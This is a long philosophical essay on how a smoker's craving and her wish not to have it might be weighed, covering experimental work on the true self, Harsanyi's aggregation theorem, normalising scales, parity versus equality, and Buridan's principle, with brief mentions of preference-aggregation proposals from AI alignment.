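If people used the word "values" as Lewis does, they should have denied that Jim values what he is pulled towards in either story. Instead, they were more willing to say that he values equality, even though he wishes he felt no pull towards it. This difference was statistically reliable, as was the difference in ratings of his true self, while ratings of his feelings and beliefs barely changed. But the average of 4.41 is close to the middle of the scale, so people agreed only mildly.

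Another of their experiments measured meta-preferences directly. The 327 adult participants read about someone who did something good or bad, either deliberately or on an overwhelming impulse, and rated how much the person wanted to have the impulse. They blamed the person less for a bad act when it was impulsive (7.24 against 7.93 on a nine-point scale), but praised impulsive and deliberate good acts about equally (6.66 against 6.96). Ratings of the true self helped explain this pattern statistically, but ratings of what the person wanted to want did not. The pattern fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it is only modest evidence.

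In a further experiment with 570 adults, the researchers told participants beforehand that the man in the story was good or evil deep down. This shifted their judgements in the predicted direction overall, which suggests that beliefs about the true self help cause these judgements. But the effect on judgements of what he valued was only a tenth of a standard deviation.

Newman and colleagues also describe an earlier study with a case close to Larry's. Some participants read about a man who desired other men but believed on reflection that homosexuality was wrong. Others read about a man who felt disgust at homosexuality but believed on reflection that it was acceptable. Liberals tended to count the accepting belief, but not the disapproving one, as part of the man's true self, while conservatives did the reverse.

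FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that Lee and Feldman repeated two other studies from the same earlier paper in 2025. They confirmed that people see morally good changes in someone as more reflective of the true self than bad ones, although one main effect was about half its original size. They did not repeat the study about inner conflict.

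The liberals and conservatives read the same descriptions of the men's attitudes and still disagreed about them, so at least some must have been reading their own morals into the story. These results don't show which of a person's desires has authority. Frankfurt could accept all of them and say that people are wrong about the self. But the results weaken any argument that relies on how natural it feels to side with the unwilling addict, since people may side with him because they think drugs are bad. Knobe adds that the desires people reject in real life are usually bad ones, which could have led philosophers to mistake a correlation for an explanation.

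A fairer test would use a desire that nobody else objects to. Knobe suggests a student who is strongly drawn to one subject but thinks on reflection that she should study another. She stays up at night reading about the first and wishes she didn't want to. He reports, again without figures, that most people see the unreflective desire as more truly hers. Nora's case can mislead in the same way as the addict's, because most readers think she would be better off not smoking. If she loved crosswords instead, and wished just as strongly that she didn't, it would be much less obvious that her wish should take priority.

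### Which views allow a tie

The views differ on whether an extrapolated Nora's desire and her equally strong wish could balance.

| View | What has authority | Could the two levels tie? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-preferences always win | Any preference about one's desires | No |
| Frankfurt's later view | Commitments she holds wholeheartedly | Only if she has reservations about the wish |
| Lewis, if only what she values counts | What she desires to desire | No |
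| Watson | What she thinks worthwhile | Yes, if she values smoking and being free of the craving equally, though this is a tie between values |
| Heathwood, applied to extrapolated desires | Neither level | Yes, if she is genuinely attracted to both |

The views that rule out a tie are the hardest to defend. The choir case counts against letting every meta-preference win, and Lewis's account excludes Nora's desire only if we also assume that mere desires don't matter. Frankfurt's later view is more plausible, and it would settle the matter for a smoker wholly committed to losing her craving. Nora isn't, because she thinks that a cigarette is worth something and that her desire for one should count for as long as it lasts. Her wish can't override that desire just by being higher-level, so their relative strength matters.

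## Putting both levels on one scale

The most direct way to compare Nora's desire with her wish is to give each a number and add the numbers. Suppose that getting a cigarette she wants counts for 6, going without for 0, and anything that goes against her wish for −6. These figures, like all the others about her, are only illustrations. She can keep the desire and smoke, keep it and abstain, or lose it, perhaps by taking a drug that ends cravings. The totals depend on what she minds.

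| Option | If she minds having the desire | If she minds being moved by it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the desire and smoke | 6 − 6 = 0 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Keep the desire and abstain | 0 − 6 = −6 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Lose the desire | 0 | 0 |

If she minds having the desire, smoking ties with losing it. Abstaining is worse than either, because she still has the craving and doesn't satisfy it. If no drug can end her cravings, her only options are smoking and abstaining, and smoking scores 6 more than abstaining. Strengthening her wish not to have the desire wouldn't change this difference. At a strength of 600, smoking would total −594 and abstaining −600.

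If she minds being moved by the desire, all three options come to 0.

Nora minds both having the craving and giving in to it, so it matters how her wish divides between them. Suppose having the craving scores −2 and giving in to it scores a further −6. Smoking then totals 6 − 2 − 6 = −2, abstaining also totals −2, and losing the desire totals 0. She has a tie about today's cigarette, but would do better without the craving. If giving in scores only −4, so that her whole wish has a strength of 6, smoking rises to 0 and ties with losing the desire, while abstaining stays at −2. So when we say that her desire and her wish are equally strong, we need to specify whether we mean the whole wish or only the part about giving in.

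### Attraction and aversion

These sums treat going without a cigarette as neutral, which many philosophers would dispute. On a common view, frustrating a desire is bad for someone in proportion to its strength, just as satisfying it is good. If Nora scores −6 for missing a cigarette she wants and +6 when her wish comes true, losing the desire totals 6, which is higher than both alternatives in either column.

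In *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, Pallies argues against the common view. If someone spills a bucket of ants over two people, one who loathes the idea of being covered in ants and one who is indifferent to it, the first is much worse off. On a day without ants, though, she is hardly better off than the indifferent person. By contrast, someone who daydreams about appearing on television gains a lot if a reporter stops her for an interview, but on other days she is hardly worse off than someone who has no interest in television.

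The desire to avoid ants is worth roughly +1 when satisfied and −5 when frustrated, while the desire to be on television is worth roughly +5 and −1. These desires could not differ in this way if both effects were proportional to a desire's strength. Raising the value of avoiding ants to match that of a television interview would also imply, absurdly, that people could improve their lives by learning to dread things that were never going to happen.

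Pallies therefore divides desire into two attitudes. Satisfying an *attraction* is good, but frustrating it is not bad. Frustrating an *aversion* is bad, but satisfying it is not good. Most desires contain some of each, and a desire's strength is something like the sum of the two.

This supports the original scoring if Nora is purely attracted to smoking and purely averse to what her wish opposes. But going without a cigarette is usually unpleasant for someone who craves one. Suppose her desire is 4 parts attraction to smoking and 2 parts aversion to going without. If she minds being moved by the desire, smoking totals 4 − 6 = −2, abstaining totals −2, and losing the desire totals 0. If she minds having it, abstaining falls to −2 − 6 = −8 and the other totals stay the same. Either way, losing the desire is now her best option.

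In the first of these cases, the tie between smoking and abstaining would hold however the 6 points were divided, because getting the cigarette always leaves her 6 better off than missing it, and giving in always takes 6 away. The ties with losing the desire are less secure, because they depend on how well off she is when she wants a cigarette and doesn't have one, compared with not wanting one at all.

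The philosopher Shelly Kagan worried that if attraction and aversion are separate attitudes, a person could have both towards the same feature of a thing, which would then be both good and bad for her. Pallies finds this acceptable and gives the example of a long car ride with an old friend with whom one now has little in common. Good and bad may mix without cancelling out, as white and black pigments do. In that case, two of Nora's zeros differ in kind, because smoking gives her both a pleasure and an annoyance, while losing the desire gives her neither.

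### Why add at all

The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that is the main argument for adding. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states it in a form meant to cover one individual's competing interests as well as several people's preferences. Applied to Nora, it concerns three rankings: one based on her desire alone, one based on her wish alone, and one that represents what she prefers overall. Each covers gambles as well as certain outcomes, and each has to satisfy four conditions, known as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms:

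- If she prefers A to B, she does not also prefer B to A.
- If she prefers neither of A and B to the other, and neither of B and C, then she prefers neither of A and C. This excludes parity, where neither option is better but they are not exactly equal.
- If she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the gamble is identical.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

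The theorem also needs *Pareto indifference*: if two prospects are equally good by her desire and equally good by her wish, they are equally good overall. Finally, all three rankings must use the same probabilities. Given these assumptions, her overall value for any prospect is

overall value = c + (w₁ × value by her desire) + (w₂ × value by her wish),

where c, w₁ and w₂ are fixed numbers.

Pareto indifference means that the overall value of an outcome depends only on its value by her desire and its value by her wish. A coin toss between two outcomes is worth the average of their values, whether measured by her desire, by her wish or overall. Averaging the desire and wish values therefore always averages the overall value, which is possible only if the overall value is a weighted sum of the two plus a constant.

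Anyone who wants to avoid the sum has to reject an assumption, most likely the second or third axiom. The theorem also allows w₁ to be negative, in which case satisfying Nora's desire would count against an option. Pitis accepts this to handle cases such as a sociopath's preferences, which a group might want to oppose. To exclude negative weights here, we would have to add the assumption that whatever is better by both her desire and her wish is better overall.

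Adding can also go wrong over time. Pitis imagines an agent who chooses each day between work and play. A day's play is worth 0.5, but its value halves with each day of delay. A day's work is worth 0.3 and loses only a tenth of its value with each day of delay. The total value is 1.00 for always playing, 3.00 for always working, and 3.20 for playing today and working from tomorrow. The agent therefore plays today. Tomorrow the totals are the same, so he plays again, and he ends up always playing, which is the plan he ranked last.

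A craving for the next ten minutes and a wish about the next ten years could combine in the same way, which may be why people keep putting off quitting smoking. Pitis proves that if the components discount the future at different rates, and the value of today's choice doesn't depend on what the agent did before, no combined preference can both satisfy the theorem's assumptions and let the agent keep to its plans. For Nora to keep to a plan to quit, her second "last cigarette" would have to count for less than her first because she had already smoked one.

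### When someone has a preference about the total

Nora's wish is about her craving, but other preferences are about how well a person's life is going overall, and these can leave the sum without a consistent value. Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, describes a man who wants a cold beer, some salty peanuts and warm weather, and gets so little of what he wants that these desires total −6. He also wants to be badly off, with a strength of 10. If he is badly off, this desire is satisfied and his total is 10 − 6 = 4, so he isn't badly off. If he isn't badly off, the desire is frustrated and his total is −10 − 6 = −16, so he is badly off. Counting the frustrated desire as 0 doesn't help, because his total would then be −6, which is still negative.

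One way out is to deny that anybody can want to be badly off. But Skow imagines a man in a bar, full of self-loathing, who understands what well-being is and sincerely reports that he wants his own to be negative. It seems forced to tell him that he doesn't. The denial also has an odd consequence. Suppose he is eating peanuts, which he wants with strength 20, and he wants to be badly off with strength 10. His total is 10, which is consistent. As he eats, he wants the peanuts less, and once that desire drops below 10 the contradiction returns. He would then have to stop wanting to be badly off, although as far as he can tell he has only become less interested in peanuts.

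Skow proposes instead that a desire can be satisfied to any degree from −1 to 1. Suppose a person's total can range from −50 to 50, and that the desire to be badly off is fully satisfied at −50, fully frustrated at 50, and in proportion between them. The man's total W then has to satisfy

W = −6 + 10 × (−W / 50),

which gives W = −5. His desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree 0.1 and contributes 1, which isn't enough to lift him above zero. Skow shows that a consistent value exists whenever the degree of satisfaction varies continuously with the total. The price is that nobody can have a desire to be badly off that switches from fully satisfied to fully unsatisfied at a sharp cut-off.

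He also notes that the paradox might not arise for theories that idealise desires, since someone who had thought more clearly might not want to be badly off. That is likely for many people, but not guaranteed. If an extrapolated smoker's disgust at her craving had turned into a wish for her whole life to go badly, we could not compare her options by simple addition. We can compare Nora's that way because her wish doesn't depend on her total.

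### What one unit is worth

So far, a 6 for Nora's desire and a 6 for her wish have meant the same amount because we stipulated it in the example. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't provide this common unit. Each set of values has an arbitrary zero and unit, like a temperature scale. If we multiplied all the values based on her wish by ten and divided their weight by ten, the overall preference would stay the same. Giving the two levels "equal weight" therefore has no definite meaning until we specify how their units compare.

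In *Normative Uncertainty*, MacAskill (2014) discusses the same problem for someone unsure which moral theory is true. A theory may imply that one wrong is three times as bad as another, yet give no way to compare either with the wrongs recognised by a rival theory. He considers Ted Lockhart's proposal to treat the best available option as equally good according to every theory, and the worst as equally bad.

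If we apply Lockhart's rule to levels of desire, every two-option conflict between them becomes an exact tie. For example, if smoking is better than abstaining by 6 according to Nora's desire, and abstaining is better by 2 according to her wish, the two options still tie.

| | By her desire | By her wish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke, original values | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Abstain, original values | 0 | 2 | 2 |
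| Smoke, rescaled | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Abstain, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rule divides 6 by 6 and 2 by 2, so both differences become 1 and their sizes are lost. The same would happen with 600 and 2. Even in the choir example, the rule would make a passing whim count as much as a deep love of singing. We can't learn anything about the singer from such a tie, because the method produces it.

Equalising the scales by another measure, such as the distance from the average option to the best one or the variance (how widely the values spread around their average), produces the same tie. When there are only two options, all these measures depend only on the gap between the options' values.

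MacAskill recommends equalising variance across all the decisions a person might face, not just the options in front of her. His example of the trouble with equalising ranges is Sophie, who has 1 per cent confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99 per cent in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. Equalising the ranges makes a lie as bad on the first theory as those ten billion lives are on the second, which implies that Sophie should refuse to lie to a murderer at her door even to save her family.

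The choice of method affects Nora too. Suppose she has ten chances to smoke. According to her desire, smoking is better by 2 on nine of them and by 10 on the tenth, which comes after a long flight. According to her wish, abstaining is better by 3 every time. Equalising the ranges means dividing the desire's values by 10 and the wish's by 3. Equalising the variances, with all twenty possible acts counted equally, means dividing by the standard deviations, 2.2 and 1.5.

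| | Nine ordinary cigarettes (desire against wish) | The cigarette after the flight (desire against wish) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal ranges | 0.2 against 1: abstain | 1 against 1: tie |
| Equal variances | 0.9 against 2: abstain | 4.5 against 2: smoke |

So the same attitudes produce a tie after the flight under one method and a clear answer under the other. MacAskill prefers variance because he thinks it gives each theory an equal say, and he cites a proof that it is the only method that does so in one natural sense of that phrase. Andrew Sepielli had objected to Lockhart that we owe fairness to people, not to theories. MacAskill accepts this where theories can be compared, but thinks that where they can't, we still need a way of deciding that isn't biased towards one of them.

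Nora's case is probably easier. Her desire and her wish belong to one person, who can trade each against other things she wants. If she would walk for twenty minutes in the rain to get a cigarette, and would do the same for a morning without cravings, that is some evidence that the two matter equally to her. Pallies similarly treats what someone would pay for an outcome as a rough measure of how much they want it.

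What Nora will pay for a cigarette is a biased proxy, because a craving can push the amount above what the cigarette is worth to her. It would be better to ask which trades the extrapolated Nora would accept on behalf of her ordinary self. Her answers would give at least a rough common unit for both levels and would distinguish a difference of 6 from a difference of 2, which equal scaling cannot do.

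### Procedures that treat the levels differently

Adding the two levels together counts a wish about a desire as one more quantity in the sum. Several proposals give the wish a different role, and they differ in how they handle exact ties.

In 1977 the economist Amartya Sen suggested that we could understand conflicts among a person's preferences by ranking the preferences themselves, and Richard Jeffrey had discussed weakness of will in related terms in 1974. Nora could rank smoking above abstaining or below it. She ranks it above, but would rather have the other ranking. This describes her without contradiction and requires no common unit, but without one we can't tell whether her desire and her wish balance. If we use her ranking of the rankings to decide what she should do, her wish wins however weak it is, which is the strict priority that the choir example counted against.

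*An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) develops Sen's suggestion into a procedure. It borrows from AGM, a theory of belief revision named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson. The agent starts with a ranking and must accept a new preference, which might come from a moral commitment or a second-order preference. She then keeps as much of the old ranking as she can.

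Suppose Nora would rather smoke than take a break without a cigarette, and would rather take that break than stay at her desk. Her wish then leads her to accept that she should stay at her desk rather than smoke. The three preferences now form a circle, so she has to give up at least one of the old ones. The procedure uses a ranking of the old comparisons:

- If "smoking over the plain break" ranks higher, she keeps it and ends up with desk, smoking, break.
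- If "the break over the desk" ranks higher, she ends up with break, desk, smoking.
- If they rank equally, she gives up both, and only "desk over smoking" remains.

In the last case the break has no place in her ranking, because she no longer has any preference connecting it to the alternatives. This is different from being indifferent between them. Haret and Wallner want her choices to be coherent and do not try to say which are right. Their method also can't balance her desire against her wish, because it assumes she accepts the new preference.

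Armstrong proposes combining a person's partial preferences, the many small judgements she makes when she thinks about particular situations. His procedure excludes judgements she would make only in extreme conditions, such as after brain surgery. It weights most of the rest by their intensity and adds them. Meta-preferences can change these weights, and very strong ones can change the method of combination.

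On this approach, Nora's wish might reduce the weight of her desire to zero. If the wish did nothing else, smoking and abstaining would be tied, but only because neither had anything in its favour, and a slight preference for saving money would break the tie. Armstrong instead combines some preferences about what kind of person to be using a smoothed version of the minimum, so that an option that does very badly on one can't make up for it by doing well on another.

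If Nora's desire and her wish not to be moved by it both belonged in that group, a plain minimum would give smoking −6 (the lower of 6 and −6) and abstaining 0, so abstaining would win, whereas adding gave a tie. Armstrong says some of his choices are fairly arbitrary and that he is looking for an adequate result because he doubts a best one exists. He also thinks there is, in a sense, no principled rate for trading one preference for another. Whether Nora's options tie could therefore depend on which group a designer puts her desire in.

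June Ku's *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* is more ambitious. It aims to define an ethical goal for an AI in full technical detail, assuming the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of human brains. The AI works out each person's beliefs and values from her brain. A later post, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, describes the next step as choosing something like a centre of gravity between different people's rational utility functions. By then Nora has a single utility function, so the procedure must already have dealt with her inner conflict.

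We could still borrow the idea and look for a centre of gravity between her desire and her wish, but two objections from the comments on Ku's summary would apply. One reader pointed out that a ranking of outcomes doesn't show whether the middle one is better than an even chance of the best or the worst, and Ku agreed that the rankings should cover gambles. The same reader noted that the compromise depends on how finely one divides the outcomes. If smoking on the balcony and smoking at the window count as two outcomes instead of one, the distances between rankings change, and a balance could disappear even though Nora's attitudes hadn't changed.

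Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to limit conflicts between levels rather than settle them. They consider AI systems that change what their users want, and distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They measure how far the layers recommend incompatible actions at each moment, then add up these measurements over time, discounting later ones if appropriate. A system may follow only policies that keep the total below a set limit.

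The measure could use how strongly each layer favours its options, but then the scales need equalising first, which brings back the problem of units. It could instead use rankings alone, but then a conflict of 6 against 2 would look the same as one of 6 against 6.

Suppose Nora's conflict carries a penalty of 1 a day, with no discounting, and the limit for a thirty-day month is 20. Her total would be 30, so a system would have to reduce the conflict, but it could do so equally well by weakening either her craving or her wish not to have it. Kanwal and Tran also limit how far and how fast a system may change someone's preferences, and require that the person still endorse the outcome at the end. A contented smoker and a contented ex-smoker could both meet that requirement.

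Kanwal and Tran recommend that the system preserve a person's future options when her preferences conflict or the system is unsure what they are. While Nora is still divided about her cravings, this would be a reason not to give her a drug that permanently ended them. The recommendation is much less helpful for deciding about a single cigarette, since she can choose differently tomorrow whether or not she smokes it.

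## What an exact tie is

Suppose smoking is worth 6 to Nora because it satisfies her desire, and refraining is worth 6 because it satisfies her wish. This would naturally be called a tie, but people can also feel evenly balanced between options that aren't equally good. *The possibility of parity* (Chang 2002) considers the choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Someone might think that neither is better, and still think so after the accountants raised their offer by ten pounds a year. If the careers had been exactly equal, the extra ten pounds would have made accounting better.

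### Adding a small improvement

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. *Parity of Value* (2007), a blog post about Chang's work, gives this example. Mozart is neither better nor worse than Michelangelo as a creative genius. A slightly improved Mozart, Mozart+, would be better than Mozart but still not better than Michelangelo. So Mozart and Michelangelo aren't equally good either. The last step relies on a principle that Broome (1997), in *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, takes to be part of logic: if x is better than y, and y is exactly as good as z, then x is better than z.

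To apply the same test to Nora, suppose a colleague offers her the cigarette free, and the saving is worth 0.1 to her. Smoking is now slightly better than it was. If it is also better than refraining, the original options may have been tied; otherwise they were not.

We can't find the answer by adding 0.1 to 6, because 6.1 is always more than 6. When we gave each option a single number, we assumed that any improvement would break the tie. We need to ask the extrapolated Nora whether smoking is now the better option. If she thinks neither is better, we misdescribed her by using those numbers.

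A single "yes" from her doesn't prove that the options were exactly equal, because the free cigarette would also have put smoking ahead if refraining had been better by 0.05. In an exact tie, any improvement to either option, however small, makes that option the better one. A "no" rules out a tie, but the reason may simply be that refraining was better by 0.5.

The change must also be an improvement overall. Chang warns in *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?* that a small improvement in one respect can make something worse overall. A tastier cigarette might be worse overall because it would strengthen the craving that Nora wishes she didn't have, so it is safer to change the price.

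### When a small improvement settles nothing

Four different relations between smoking and refraining could look like balance.

| Relation | What it means | After smoking improves by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good | They have exactly the same value | Smoking is better |
| On a par | They are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | They may still be on a par |
| Incomparable | No comparison of their overall value holds | They may still be incomparable |
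| Indeterminate | Nothing settles which is better | It may still be indeterminate |

The small-improvement test alone can't establish parity, which Chang proposed, because incomparable options would give the same result. Her case against incomparability starts with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad composer. Michelangelo is clearly a greater genius than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Suppose Talentlessi improved little by little until he was as good as Mozart. Chang thinks that in a case like this no single small step could make a comparable pair incomparable. If she is right, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

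For Nora, we could start with a damp, half-smoked cigarette that she would clearly do better to refuse, and improve it in small steps until it was as good as the one in her drawer. Chang reports Andersson's objection that this begs the question, because small steps can add up to any difference, including the difference between incomparable things. Chang replies that she makes the claim only about certain cases and asks readers to consider them, so her argument rests heavily on intuition.

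Chang (2005), in *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice*, argues that parity also differs from equality when someone makes a series of choices. Suppose that, for Nora, refraining from smoking is on a par with smoking a free cigarette and also with smoking one she pays for. She turns down the free one, then five minutes later buys another just like it. Each choice seems permissible, but she has paid for something she could have had for free. Chang concludes that after refusing the free cigarette, Nora may no longer choose the paid one over refraining. Equally good options need no such restriction, because swapping between them never leaves her with less. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, Chang is more permissive about such losses, arguing that hard cases exist partly to let people change direction.

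Broome thinks the small improvement fails to settle which option is better because that is indeterminate. He compares an adventurous career with a secure one, varying the secure career's salary. The secure career is better if its salary is high enough, and the adventurous one is better if that salary is low enough. At some salaries in between, it may be neither true nor false that the secure career is better.

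Nora's case could be like this if nothing settled exactly how much her wish counts against her desire. Suppose any weight for the wish between 0.8 and 1.2 is acceptable. Refraining is then worth between 4.8 and 7.2, while smoking is worth 6. Smoking is better if the weight is below 1 and worse if it is above 1. The free cigarette raises the value of smoking to 6.1, so smoking is now better for weights below about 1.017. Broome would say it is now "more true" that smoking is better, but still not true. For smoking to be better on every acceptable weight, its value would have to rise from 6 to more than 7.2.

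Broome's main argument uses the collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, but not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. He imagines naming a new suburb of Canberra after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have one, with Exe and Wye as the two candidates. Suppose the claim that Wye is the greater of the two is false, while the same claim about Exe is not false. Exe should then obviously get the suburb. Broome thinks this could be obvious only if Exe were greater.

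Suppose that over a range of salaries it was definitely false that either career was better. The collapsing principle would then require that range to have sharp edges, with an exact salary at which the secure career stopped being better. Broome finds it hard to believe in a boundary that nobody could detect. He admits that his own view also needs a sharp boundary, between salaries at which it is true that the secure career is better and salaries at which it is neither true nor false. But he considers this the smaller problem.

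Chang objects that we can settle vague cases by stipulation. If it is vague whether a man is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and no question remains. But someone who stipulates that banking is a better career for her than interior design hasn't found out whether it is. This objection has some force in Nora's case. If she picked 0.95 as the weight of her wish, she would get an answer but would probably still wonder whether 0.95 was right. Broome could reply that there is no right weight.

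The dispute is unresolved. In *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, Broome later defended his view with two general arguments, which he called inconclusive, and a third specific to betterness. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and vagueness*, doubts that vagueness rules out incommensurability and offers a model that contains both. *How It All Relates*, a doctoral thesis, rejects the collapsing argument but concludes that one of the three standard relations always holds, even if it is sometimes indeterminate which. On all these views, two options can seem balanced without being determinately equal.

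### How often exact ties happen

If desires vary continuously in strength, exact ties should almost never happen. Broome shows that at most one point on a continuous chain can be exactly as good as a given alternative, since every point above it is better than the alternative and every point below it is worse. For example, if Nora's desire has a strength of 6 and her wish was equally likely to have any strength from 0 to 10, the probability of an exact match is zero. A match would still be possible, but it might seem too unlikely to need a theory.

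However, some methods of combining attitudes routinely produce ties. Rescaling Nora's two levels to the same range made every conflict between two options a tie. Counting the considerations on each side produces a tie whenever the counts are equal. If Nora rates each attitude on an ordinary questionnaire with a whole number from 0 to 10, and every pair of ratings is equally likely, the two ratings will match one time in eleven. We may learn little about Nora from such ties, but anyone who uses these methods still has to decide what to do about them.

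Measurement also has limited precision. Suppose nobody, including the extrapolated Nora, can detect a difference smaller than 0.1. A gap of 0.03 would then be indistinguishable from a tie. According to Chang, the philosopher James Griffin would treat "roughly equal" options just like equally good ones. That seems sensible here, since choosing the worse option would leave Nora only 0.03 worse off.

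Treating indistinguishable options as equal is riskier when done repeatedly. If three cigarettes are worth 6, 6.08 and 6.16, Nora can't distinguish the first from the second or the second from the third, but she can distinguish the first from the third, so they can't all be equal. Chang makes a related objection to Nien-hê Hsieh's suggestion that things are equally good if they belong to the same "clump" of value. A thing and a slightly better version of it could belong to the same clump, and Chang replies that this is not equality as we know it.

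Limited precision also affects the small-improvement test. If Nora couldn't notice a saving worth 0.05, she might say that neither option was better after one was improved by that amount, even though the original options were exactly tied. A more sensitive test would correct this mistake, but it would not make options that are on a par equal.

### Whether a desire has a single strength

So far, we have assumed that we could in principle compare the strength of Nora's desire with that of her wish. Philosophers often assume something similar when they appeal to the *law of desire*, according to which someone who wants two incompatible things will, other things being equal, pursue the one she wants more if she acts at all.

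The philosopher Joshua Gert has argued that when two desires conflict, we often shouldn't describe one as weaker than, stronger than or equal to the other. His argument doesn't depend on vagueness or on our difficulty in measuring desires. He suggests that we may need two values to describe a desire's power to motivate, neither of which is its strength.

For example, one value might be the most that Nora would put up with to satisfy a desire, and the other might be how little it takes to put her off. She might be willing to walk for an hour in the rain to get a cigarette, yet on another evening happily stay in because the shop is ten minutes away. Her desire need not have changed. A single number would have to be high to explain the walk and low to explain the evening at home. If her wish also had two values, it could rank above her desire on one and below it on the other, and slightly strengthening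 either attitude might not change this.

Gert makes a similar proposal, which Chang discusses. He represents an option's value by a range, and counts one option as better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. Suppose smoking has a range of 4 to 8 and refraining has a range of 5 to 7. The free cigarette moves smoking's range to 4.1 to 8.1, but the ranges still overlap, so neither option is better.

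Chang objects that options can never count as equal under Gert's rule. Even an option compared with itself would not count as equal, though it has the same range and is exactly as good. She shows that, given some plausible assumptions, only one rule for ranges allows for parity. Under that rule, two options are on a par when one's range extends both above and below the other's, as in Nora's case.

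She doubts this rule too. Apple, orange and pineapple juice might all be on a par for taste, while a mixture of any two might be better than either of them alone but not better than the third. Ranges can't represent this, because if three drinks are on a par, their ranges have to nest inside one another, and any drink better than those with the widest and narrowest ranges must also be better than the one with the middle range.

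Burdman (2025), in *Dimensions of Desire Strength*, argues that a desire can be strong in several ways, including how intensely it is felt, how much it moves someone to act, how long it lasts and how often it recurs. He doesn't think any of these is the true measure of strength. He cites research in which smokers reported stronger cravings when they expected to be able to smoke soon. Nora's craving might similarly feel overwhelming just before her break, while she barely feels a wish she has had for years. The craving would then be more intense, even though the wish might be more persistent. So when we give both a strength of 6, we have to say what we are measuring. Here, we are measuring the trades that the extrapolated Nora would accept.

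### Equal desires and slow decisions

Equal desires also appear in a puzzle about self-control. To control herself, Nora has to resist what she most wants to do. But by the law of desire, if she acts intentionally, she does what she most wants to do. So self-control seems to be impossible.

Coren replies in *Equal Desires and Self-Control* that the standard accounts wrongly assume that a person's strongest desire must be stronger than all her others, when two desires can be equally strong. If Nora wants to smoke as much as she wants to refrain, and she refrains, she has resisted one of her strongest desires while acting on another. This avoids the contradiction only when the desires are tied, and people also seem to show self-control when a craving is stronger. It also leaves open why Nora's refraining was self-control rather than luck, since the strengths of her desires favoured neither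 option.

Coren argues that equal desires are possible whenever someone is trying to decide, drawing on *Buridan's Principle* by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport (1984). Lamport argues that nothing can guarantee a choice between separate options within a fixed time if the choice depends on a continuously varying input. The paper's title comes from an old problem about an ass that starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

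The bales are at 0 and 1, and the ass can start at either bale or anywhere between them. If it starts at a bale, it stays there. Lamport assumes that the ass's position after an hour depends continuously on its starting position, so the final position never jumps as we gradually move the start. As we move the start from 0 to 1, the final position must therefore pass through every position between. So from some starting positions, the ass hasn't reached either bale after an hour. The same argument works for any length of time, including one long enough for the ass to starve.

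Nora might try to avoid this problem by resolving to go without a cigarette if she is still undecided after five minutes. Lamport points out that she would then face the same problem in deciding whether she is still undecided. Random disturbances don't remove it either. A vibration might knock a ball off a knife edge, but it could equally keep a falling ball on. He accepts that long delays are extremely unlikely in most cases, which explains why nobody finds asses starving between bales of hay. The probability that a well-designed computer circuit has still not settled into one state falls exponentially with time.

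The argument depends on continuity. *Why You Can't Build an Arbiter*, a mathematical paper on decision circuits, warns that one has to prove continuity for the device in question, and that some reasonable models mixing discrete and continuous variables do allow reliable decisions. Lamport says that no experiment with finite precision could show whether continuity holds. He concludes that, in practice, a decision may occasionally take much longer than expected.

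His proof doesn't depend on how good the bales are. If one were twice as big, the ass might walk further to reach it, but there would still be starting positions from which it took too long to decide. So if Nora stands at the drawer for her whole break, we can't conclude that smoking and refraining are equally good, or even on a par. She might be slow to choose when one option is clearly better, and she might instantly pick one of two identical tins of soup. Her slowness doesn't show that her desires are equally strong either, unless we assume that only equally strong desires leave a person undecided.

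### What an added reason can settle

If smoking and refraining are exactly tied, the free cigarette makes smoking better by Nora's own standards, and she would be making a mistake if she refrained. Any other reason that counted by her standards would also break the tie, however slight it was.

If the options are on a par, Nora can take the free cigarette or go without, and neither choice need be a mistake. She may choose on the basis of the saving, but she doesn't have to. A larger reason might make one option better. With the ranges of 4 to 8 and 5 to 7, and Chang's rule for comparing them, smoking would have to improve by 1 to be the better option. Without that improvement, Nora could still use a rule such as "when in doubt, save the money" to choose, but the rule would not make the chosen option better.

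## What the agent's own preferences can settle

If smoking and refraining are exactly tied, Nora could ask which of her two attitudes she would rather see win. A preference about that would be third-order, since it concerns a wish about a desire. Even a faint preference might be enough, because anything that counts by her own standards breaks an exact tie.

But Nora may not have a third-order preference. Many people wish they wanted different things without ever forming a view about whether such wishes should prevail, and more time to reflect doesn't guarantee that they will form one. Or her third-order preferences might balance, if she wants to be someone who sticks to her resolutions and wants just as much to be someone at peace with her own tastes. She could then look for a fourth-order preference. The regress is less threatening here than it was for the authority of higher-order preferences,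 because she only needs to find one level where her preferences are unequal, though there may be no such level.

She may also have counted the preference already. Suppose she wants her wish to win because she dislikes planning her day around a craving. That dislike is also why she has the wish, so it is already part of the 6 on that side, and adding a point for it would count it twice. Suppose instead that she wants her wish to win because she started giving up cigarettes in March and likes to finish what she starts. This is a new consideration, since it would favour refraining even if she didn't mind the craving. But it belonged in the sum from the beginning, and the options only looked tied because she had left it out.

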